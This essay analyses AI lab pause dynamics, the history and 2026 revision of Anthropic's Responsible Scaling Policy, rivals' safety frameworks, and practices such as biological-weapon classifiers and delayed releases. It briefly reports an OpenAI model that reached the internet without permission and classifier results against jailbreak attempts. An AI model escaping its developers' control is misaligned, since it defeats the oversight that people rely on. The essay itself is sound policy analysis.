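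A pause is harder to coordinate when more companies are involved. Even if OpenAI were worried about the risks, it would have to consider Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, and might not join unless Google and xAI did too. If four rivals each had a 70% chance of joining and decided independently, all four would join only 24% of the time. In practice, each company would watch the others. Every new member would make the pause look more serious, but would also increase the reward for the last company still training.

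There is little evidence on whether Anthropic's rivals would follow it if it paused, and it points both ways. In June 2026, the day before Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause, OpenAI argued in a report that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, quote the report as saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. A company with that view might support a law requiring a pause, but it could also use that view as an excuse not to follow a competitor that paused voluntarily.

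On the other hand, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got onto the internet without permission, and Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. So these companies will sometimes stop when their own models worry them, but that doesn't mean they will stop because a rival has. When Anthropic announced a training delay in November, OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing limits on superintelligence, a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

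Anthropic seems to expect ambitious rivals, since it warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). That case is the second row of the table, but the warning doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is.

### Everyone is the good side

Buterin joined the debate on November 28, objecting that Plan C depends on knowing who the good companies are. He compared it with an openly domineering post by an American tech entrepreneur and concluded that the two plans are functionally the same, although Alexander's is far more thoughtful. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it faster than the bad guys.

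He takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which distinguished between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A logical argument is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for good and bad people. Building AI quickly is symmetric, since a data centre trains a reckless company's model just as well as a careful company's. If everyone who felt sure of their own virtue followed Plan C, everyone would race.

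Buterin thinks the people around the leading AI companies have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook, with aims most of humanity could share, to a "small-coalition" one, in which a few people win and then do good. His objection is partly moral, but it also has a strategic side that fits the table. If Anthropic's friends say publicly that it plans to get as far ahead as possible before the critical moment, a worried rival has good reason to think Anthropic will never stop first, and to keep racing.

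Alexander replied, in a passage reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that this might not happen. But he doesn't think the better side has to surrender if no bargain is reached. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask Democrats, whom he considers the lesser of two evils, to drop out mid-election and let the Republicans win.

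Pace thought these comparisons missed what is wrong with joining the race, and on December 3 he offered others. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it breaks up the cartels' plot, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

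Pace's analogies are about what an authority that can stop both sides should do, and they make a good case for regulation. Alexander's are about what one contestant should do when no authority is stepping in, which is closer to Anthropic's position. But Ukraine's army doesn't risk wiping out everyone in Ukraine by accident, whereas Anthropic's leaders think a mistake with AI could do something like that, and Pace is right that this difference matters.

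The pause Irving proposed is more like a ceasefire that one side begins and offers to extend if the other side stops shooting, so neither analogy fits it. Countries do this without surrendering, though they risk the enemy using the time to bring up supplies. Decker says AI companies may see calls for a pause as a ploy, like a request for a ceasefire from an enemy caught unprepared. If so, a company that is ahead can make the offer much more convincingly than one that is falling behind, because it has more to lose by stopping. Anthropic's leaders don't emphasise this use of its position at the frontier.

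### Less than a month

The day after Buterin's post, the LessWrong user CA23 attacked Plan C on more practical grounds. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause there and spend its lead on alignment research. Anthropic would then complete the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gamble on a "pivotal act", which usually means one decisive action after which nobody else can cause a catastrophe with AI.

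Amodei has never described the company's plan this way. CA23's account of the intentions behind it is a guess, but it is close to Plan C. CA23 also concedes that there are few other detailed plans for reaching safety, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

CA23's most damaging point is that on present trends Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month. People outside the companies can't check this forecast well because the companies keep their best models private for a time. But it isn't outlandish, since Amodei himself says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Ryan Greenblatt called a three-month lead optimistic.

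A month is very short for this purpose. Anthropic's current training delay is longer, at six weeks or more, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If preparing for one ordinary new generation takes longer than the whole lead, it's hard to see how a month would be enough for a superintelligent one. Defenders of Plan C can reply that by then AI systems will do the research much faster than people. That might be true, but the researchers would have to trust the work of the same systems they were trying to make safe.

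Anthropic would also have to find "the last possible moment" to pause without knowing how far its rivals had got. If it began its final pause a few weeks early, it would waste its lead on a model that wasn't yet dangerous, and if it began a few weeks late, it would already have built something it couldn't control.

Alexander's joint pause could make the lead longer, because if every American frontier company stopped together, the lead that mattered would be their lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei says is 6 to 12 months most of the time. But Plan C would need OpenAI, Google and the rest to agree to pause at the most valuable moment in their industry's history. Alexander wants Plan C as insurance against a failure to coordinate, and this version also requires coordination, although among fewer parties. If the companies could agree to pause then but not to a shorter pause now, the best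 explanation is probably that they would be more frightened by then.

### An example in months

The result of a pause would depend on both how far ahead Anthropic is and how likely its rivals are to join. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic is three months ahead and pauses for two months. If its rivals join, everyone stops for a year and Anthropic keeps its three-month lead. If nobody joins, it resumes with a one-month lead. The goal is to get as many months as possible for safety work without a less careful company overtaking Anthropic.

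Without a pause, Anthropic has its three months to use at the end. A pause gives it 15 months if others follow and one month if they don't. If the chance that others follow is 20%, it can expect (0.2 × 15) + (0.8 × 1), or 3.8 months, so the pause is worth trying. If the chance is 10%, it can expect only 2.4 months and should carry on. The break-even chance is one in seven, or about 14%.

The next table gives the break-even chance for other leads, and for a company that stops for good unless others join.

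| Anthropic's lead | Pauses for two months, then resumes | Stops for good unless others join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 8% |
| 3 months | 14% | 20% |
| 6 months | 14% | 33% |

The option to resume matters most when the lead is long. With a six-month lead, Anthropic would need a one-in-three chance of being followed to justify stopping for good, but only a one-in-seven chance to justify trying Irving's version. With a one-month lead, the two are equally easy to justify because Anthropic has so little to lose. CA23 presents its forecast as a criticism of Plan C, but the forecast supports stopping, because the fallback is worth less when the lead is shorter.

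These figures include the time Anthropic would lose by being overtaken, but not the greater chance that a less careful company would be first. That omission makes pausing look better than it should, especially in the top row. The figures also leave out the value of the alignment research Anthropic's staff would do during its two months alone, and that omission makes pausing look worse than it should.

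Most importantly, the table leaves out that a month's pause now may be worth less than a month's pause later. If researchers learn four times as much per month from the models that exist at the end, a year's joint pause today is worth only three months then. The break-even chance for a company three months ahead then rises from 14% to 40%. This is the best argument for waiting, but the factor of four is a guess, like everything else here. Anyone who thinks, as Alexander does, that one company's example would hardly change the odds of a wider pause should reject every option in the table.

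### What Anthropic would give up

Anthropic would gradually lose the ability to study the most capable models. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate, notes that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They did theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments, and the essay calls the results "pretty bad". This is evidence that alignment research needs capable models, but Anthropic would still have Claude, and more people to study it. The loss would be small after two months but serious after two years, because by then rivals' models might behave in ways that Claude never had.

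The same essay claims that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. If so, Irving's plan to move people from capabilities to alignment would be hard to police, since some of the alignment work would also make Claude more capable. Rivals might reasonably say that Anthropic hadn't really stopped.

Anthropic wouldn't lose its revenue at once, since people could keep using Claude. But if it were the only company to stop, its customers would begin to leave as other companies released better models. Nobody knows how quickly they would leave, but it would be much sooner than in a joint pause. Anthropic would also still have to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

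Investors might leave before customers do. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI's recent progress depends on heavy investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably turn into a long slump because the money wouldn't come back. That argument is about the whole field, and one company's pause wouldn't stop investment in the others. But the danger to Anthropic is greater, because investors who sold its shares could buy into a competitor. Irving's way back would work only if Anthropic could still raise the money for it.

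The effect on Anthropic's influence is harder to assess. Amodei says the race to the top works best when Anthropic is among the leading developers, and a company with old models would probably matter less to recruits and ministers. However, stopping would be the most expensive safety practice any frontier company had adopted. Some researchers would presumably turn down OpenAI because it hadn't stopped, and if rivals really do copy safety practices that attract recruits, OpenAI would have a reason to stop too.

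### What it might gain

The main gain would be that people believed Anthropic's warning about AI. Critics such as Karpf say that Anthropic's proposals protect its own lead, which would be hard to argue once the company had given up that lead. The closest evidence comes from resignations like Coxon's, which show that the public pays attention when somebody gives up money to make a point. No frontier company has ever stopped in protest at the race, so all estimates of how legislators or rivals would respond, including Alexander's low one, are guesses.

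The race would also have one fewer competitor. How much it slowed would depend partly on where Anthropic's people and computers went. If the company closed, OpenAI and Google could hire its researchers and rent its data centres, and might move faster as a result. If it kept its staff working on alignment, as Irving suggests, its rivals couldn't get the researchers or the data centres while the pause lasted. SURA does worse in this respect because it asks the most worried employees to leave.

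A short pause would also give Anthropic practice at stopping. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, writing for himself rather than for the company, lists three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety research, the ability to judge risks, and "capability restraint" (the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it). Plan C puts off most of the restraint until the final weeks and needs it to work the first time. A company that had already halted its training runs once, moved its researchers to other work and faced its shareholders afterwards would know better whether it could do so again when it mattered most.

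## Did rivals adopt Anthropic's safety framework, and did it last?

Most of Anthropic's main rivals adopted a similar safety framework, at least on paper. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 eleven other companies had published something like it. Nearly all of them included some version of Anthropic's promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. It is much less clear that they did so because of Anthropic, since governments and outside evaluators were asking for the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew most of its own promise.

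### How the first policy worked

The policy that Anthropic (2023) published was a set of if-then rules. If a model could do certain dangerous things, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards ready before it went further. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

- ASL-1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program.
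- ASL-2 was for the models of the time, including Claude 2. They might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine wouldn't find, but too unreliably to be useful.
- ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that passed half of a set of tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help.
- Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

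By a catastrophe it meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, caused directly by a model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards, one for having a model at that level and one for letting people use it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that terrorists and criminal hackers were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

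The commitment to stop worked like this:

1. Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities every time its effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) grows fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. The tests are meant to give a warning early, while the model is still some way short of the real danger.
3. If a model sets off the warning and the security for the next level isn't ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates.
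4. If the danger is real, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks it away and considers deleting it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe with AI and Anthropic's models could help prevent it. Otherwise, rivals' actions did not excuse Anthropic from following the policy. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a model might move down a level if the world's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

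### Who followed, and when

The table shows when each company first published a framework of this kind. The last column, taken from the survey METR updated in December 2025, shows whether the company had set conditions for halting a model's development, its deployment (release to users), or both.

| Company | First published | Months after Anthropic | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Both |
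| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Both |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Both |
| Naver (South Korea) | June 2024 | 9 | Deployment |
| Magic | July 2024 | 10 | Development |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 (United Arab Emirates) | February 2025 | 17 | Both |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | Deployment |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 | Deployment |
| Cohere (Canada) | February 2025 | 17 | Neither |
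| Nvidia | Early 2025 | About 17 | Development |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | None in METR's survey | – | – |

In the post announcing the policy's 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) counted its influence on other companies as a success and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did, but DeepMind took a little longer.

The most important gap in adoption is among the Chinese companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists all three among the companies that had promised to publish one but hadn't. Amodei's main argument against a pause is that China would carry on, so this example of the race to the top had the least visible effect on the competitors he worries about most.

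### What the others copied

All twelve companies in METR's survey described safeguards for released models, ways to hold themselves accountable, and a procedure for updating their safety frameworks. Eleven had measures against theft of their models, and nine had capability thresholds. Only seven said they would test a model in a way that brought out its full abilities, which matters because a company can make a model appear to be below any threshold by testing it badly.

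Most of the twelve included the demanding part, the promise to stop. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Some of the wording is very firm. Microsoft said that if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until it could. G42 said much the same about any model it couldn't secure.

Other companies left themselves more room:

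- OpenAI would halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" threshold until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. But its chief executive, or somebody he chose, made the final decisions on deployment and could accept whatever risk remained.
- Google DeepMind didn't quite promise to stop. It gave examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, and in one of them its security matched that of other models with similar abilities.
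- Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same thing, Meta's would presumably no longer be unique.
- xAI set numbers. It would release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and that was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

xAI deserves some credit for setting a limit that outsiders can check, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass it. Meta's word "uniquely" matters more, because it lets in the excuse that Anthropic had ruled out in its 2023 footnote. The companies copied the structure of the policy more faithfully than its refusal to let a competitor's behaviour lower the standard.

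### Imitation or a common cause

Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, but it didn't invent the idea. In the 2023 document, it credited alignment researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now called METR), who were already developing a general framework for responsible scaling. They wanted other companies to adopt it too, so OpenAI might have done so even if Anthropic had never existed.

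Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, including what it called responsible capability scaling. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its own framework the month after the summit.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies at the time, according to the first edition of METR's survey. Four more companies signed later. Most of the later frameworks appeared in the month of the deadline, and the Seoul promise could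 also explain their halting clauses.

Meta published its safety framework a week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Adler uses this delay to show that the race to the top is slow. But the date suggests that Meta was keeping a promise to governments, and if so, the delay is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's example spreads.

Of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul, METR's index lists six with no framework and two more, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. That leaves twelve, the same number as in the survey, so METR knew of no company that had published a full framework without signing. But signing didn't guarantee a full framework, since eight of the twenty hadn't produced one.

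California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for frameworks of this kind, but they can't explain the first wave. Both date from the second half of 2025, when all twelve companies had already published at least a draft. The laws do make it harder for a company to abandon its framework altogether.

If companies were copying Anthropic rather than responding to the same pressures, their policies would be expected to share odd details with its own, and a few such details do appear. Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, began its list of dangers with "Our current understanding suggests at least", the exact words with which Anthropic had begun its own. Naver planned to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Anthropic had used the same three-month interval and a sixfold safety margin.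 METR's *Published company policies* mentions that METR also gives companies advice and example drafts, so the similarities aren't conclusive for Naver. But Magic's wording is hard to explain unless Magic took it from Anthropic's document or both companies worked from the same draft.

The order of publication also fits what Amodei says about recruiting. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete most directly with Anthropic for safety researchers, were the first rivals to publish, before the Seoul summit. But both already employed many people who worried about the same dangers, which could explain their speed just as well.

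Anthropic's example most likely led OpenAI and DeepMind to release their frameworks some months earlier and gave everyone a model to work from, while the Seoul promise produced most of the others. Some of Anthropic's influence probably reached Meta and Amazon through Seoul, because governments could ask for frameworks more easily once a company had shown what one looked like. Internal records showing when OpenAI and DeepMind began drafting, and what prompted them, would be much stronger evidence than the publication dates.

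### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic first loosened the policy in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, traces how the narrow emergency exception of 2023 grew into a general one. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to press the US government for regulation.

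The third version, dated February 24, 2026, changed the policy much more. The table compares its wording with the first policy and with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the change.

| Edition | When Anthropic would hold back | What it would do if rivals were careless |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it can't meet its own safety rules | Hold back anyway, except in an extreme emergency |
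| May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards make the risk acceptable | It might lower its safeguards, while admitting the danger and lobbying for regulation |
| February 2026 | If clearly ahead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do. The stricter measures, including security that could keep out most government hackers, are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

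Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic must then do at least as well as those competitors.

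Anthropic has promised no delay in the ordinary situation between those two, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Leads at the frontier are short, so the promise about a significant lead may hardly ever apply, and a single reckless company is enough to cancel the other promise. Anthropic replaced something like a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to pause under conditions that are unlikely to be met.

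In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public purpose. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals on which it will grade itself, though it says these are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but warmed to it, largely because of these documents. They also point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had.

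### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is the usual argument against a unilateral pause, and Anthropic promised to pause in 2023 even though it could have made the same argument then as in 2026.

Anthropic's post about the revision gives reasons that did come from experience. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, everyone would see the danger and governments would act. Instead, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such trials finish.

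Governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The last of these reasons matters most. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether they were necessary, because they were practical to implement. It credits the policy with leading it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But at the next level, taking precautions under the same uncertainty might have meant stopping development for years.

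Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced the company to pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A reader of Leahy and Gabe's 2023 essay had predicted this, writing that a company which had just accepted the promise of $4 billion from Amazon had a big incentive to say "we're not at ASL-3 yet". This pressure is a good reason to doubt that a company can police its own promise to stop, but it is also a reason to give the decision to someone else. Under the new policy, the chief executive still approves the reports.

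### Whether it broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic shouldn't pause merely because it once said it would, and he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. He thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

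Much of the argument is about Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later warned that AI could kill everyone. When somebody complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, he replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. After the revision, he said he had only been explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

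Hubinger is right that Anthropic had always reserved the power to amend the policy with its board's approval. But in 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level. Few readers would have guessed from this that it might remove the commitment to pause. The 2024 exception was a clearer warning, which is why Williams and Freund are less troubled than others. They already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause and that its promise was conditional in principle.

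They do see one loss. If Anthropic had stopped because it couldn't make a model safe, that would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. It won't have the same effect if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report concluding that the danger is unacceptable but says it will go ahead anyway. They also think a company that says only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation.

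Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defends the new commitments as the ones with the most leverage in a political environment that turned out worse than the company expected. That may well be true, but the old commitment was supposed to matter most in that environment, because Anthropic's own promise would have added very little if governments had required everyone to stop.

Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that really hurt the company, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. The closest it has come is the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026. That is probably too short to count, but no clause of the new policy obviously required it. Anthropic may therefore be more willing to hold back than its written promises suggest, though the new policy gives outsiders less to hold it to.

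### The second framework

Anthropic now uses another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. The company says the RSP should stay focused on the worst risks, and that it will deal with any legal requirements beyond those risks separately.

The separation matters because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so promises in the compliance document can have legal force, while those in the RSP are voluntary. Nathan Calvin complains, in the list that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework alongside its main one, and that the weaker one contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. The danger from AI that does AI research would first appear in internal use. Amodei defends both the compliance framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

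A company can reasonably want to revise a long, experimental safety policy without asking a lawyer about every sentence. But this flexibility means regulators can enforce less of what Anthropic has promised. If rivals copy the arrangement, they too could advertise a higher standard than the one that legally binds them.

### Does the pressure also run downward?

When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, some of its rivals already had similar exceptions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its rules if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. According to The Decoder, the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews.

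Anthropic, which had warned of a race to the bottom, was among the first companies to let its standards depend on its rivals. It adopted its own, broader exception six months before OpenAI did, so the dates don't support the conclusion that OpenAI started the decline and Anthropic gave in to it. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's exception, or both companies may have taken the idea from METR, which had suggested escape clauses of this kind in 2023.

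OpenAI's exception was in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the change to its rules, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. After February 2026, Anthropic's policy had no equivalent limits. If the other companies' frameworks hadn't changed since METR's survey, OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 all had firmer promises to halt than Anthropic, which they had supposedly imitated.

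If one company released a model that gave real help with biological weapons and had poor safeguards, three others could follow looser rules without breaking their commitments. OpenAI could relax its rules, Meta could say that its own model no longer uniquely enables the attack, and Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because a careless competitor had caught up.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* treats Anthropic's revision as part of a wider retreat. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that they might have avoided the race if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Yet around the time of the revision, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost government business as a result. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes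 that a company that takes a stand now deserves more faith than one that promises to do so later.

Williams and Freund fear that other companies will treat the revision as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. OpenAI, at least, did the opposite in November 2026, when it introduced safety cases.

The new policy does have one clause that pushes Anthropic to improve its safeguards. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy this clause. If any do, that will be much better evidence that companies imitate Anthropic than the 2025 frameworks were, because no summit agreement or law calls for such a clause.

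## Which of Anthropic's other safety practices have rivals taken up?

OpenAI now has some version of most of Anthropic's best-known safety practices, and Google DeepMind has several of them. This is weaker evidence for the race to the top than it sounds, because OpenAI started some of these practices first and had its own reasons for others. No rival seems to have matched two practices that plainly cost Anthropic sales. Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised on the same day as Anthropic and then delivered in a narrower form. OpenAI has also slowed down, but each time after one of its own models misbehaved.

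### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic's main defence against biological misuse is a set of classifiers. These smaller models read the user's question and Claude's answer as it appears, and cut the answer off if it looks like help with a weapon. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that such classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to trick Claude from 86% to 4.4%, but needed about 24% more computing power. It deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of its ASL-3 safeguards.

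OpenAI did something similar that July. When it released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, it treated a model as highly capable in biology for the first time and added more monitoring and blocking. Google took precautions with its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model in August. The companies' models probably became good at biology at about the same time, and each company did what it had already planned. The order of events also fits imitation, but two or three months is a short time to copy a system like this, and OpenAI had already been studying the danger. In January 2024 it published a trial in which 100 biologists and students worked through the steps of creating a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4's help.

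Amodei complains that rivals advertise looser filters. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, he gives two reasons for Anthropic's stricter ones. Anthropic had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and it had blocked what might have been real attempts to make weapons. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026), several of those attempts came from scientists. Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, objected that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

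A rival's looser filter is better if it stops as many attackers and turns away fewer honest biologists. Only a common test of all the companies' filters would show whether it does.

Developers can't copy this practice for open-weight models, which include many of the Chinese ones. The filters run on the developer's own computers, so anyone who downloads a model gets it without the filters. To protect such a model, its developer would have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data or try to remove it afterwards.

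### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026. During that time, it let selected organisations use a preview version to find and fix flaws in important software, so that defenders had a head start on attackers.

Companies had held models back before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, while Amodei worked there, and spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before it came out in 2023. OpenAI lost less by waiting in those cases because no competitor was close behind.

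A better test of Anthropic's influence is what OpenAI did with Astra, its own model with dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. By September 11 Astra was on the market. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that use was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

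At most five weeks had passed since the finding, compared with four months for Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI may have had Astra earlier than August 7 and could learn from the safeguards Anthropic had already built. But OpenAI's account of that summer describes tighter security and more monitoring, with no period when only chosen defenders could use the model.

It is also hard to know how freely Anthropic made its choice. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list of sacrifices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them, in ways the public couldn't see.

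### Model cards and risk reports

AI companies usually publish a "model card" or "system card" that describes how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic didn't start this practice. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018, and OpenAI published a long one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's card for Claude 2. Some companies publish the card after releasing the model. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August.

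Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models together, which is more unusual. METR has reviewed several of them, and Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already rely on these. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it hasn't promised that its documents will meet that standard yet. The proposal is in one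 way more demanding than Anthropic's practice of publishing Risk Reports on a schedule, because OpenAI's researchers would have to make their argument before a particular training run could continue.

OpenAI may have taken some of this from Anthropic, but it had other reasons too. It published the guidelines during a pause that one of its own models had caused. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has sections on "systemic risk" and "model reporting", terms from the European Union's code of practice. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach also suggests that shared regulatory pressure may explain why the safety frameworks are similar.

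### Written rules and interpretability

Anthropic described constitutional AI in December 2022 and published Claude's principles in May 2023. OpenAI's Model Spec came out a year later. Amodei counts the Model Spec as a success for the race to the top, but OpenAI had published some of its guidelines for human reviewers in February 2023, three months before Anthropic published Claude's principles.

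The two documents also had different uses at first. Claude judged answers against its constitution during training, while OpenAI intended the Model Spec mainly as guidance for its researchers and the people who rated answers. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a method in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them before answering. This is much closer to Anthropic's approach, and OpenAI's researchers certainly knew Anthropic's work, so Anthropic probably had some influence.

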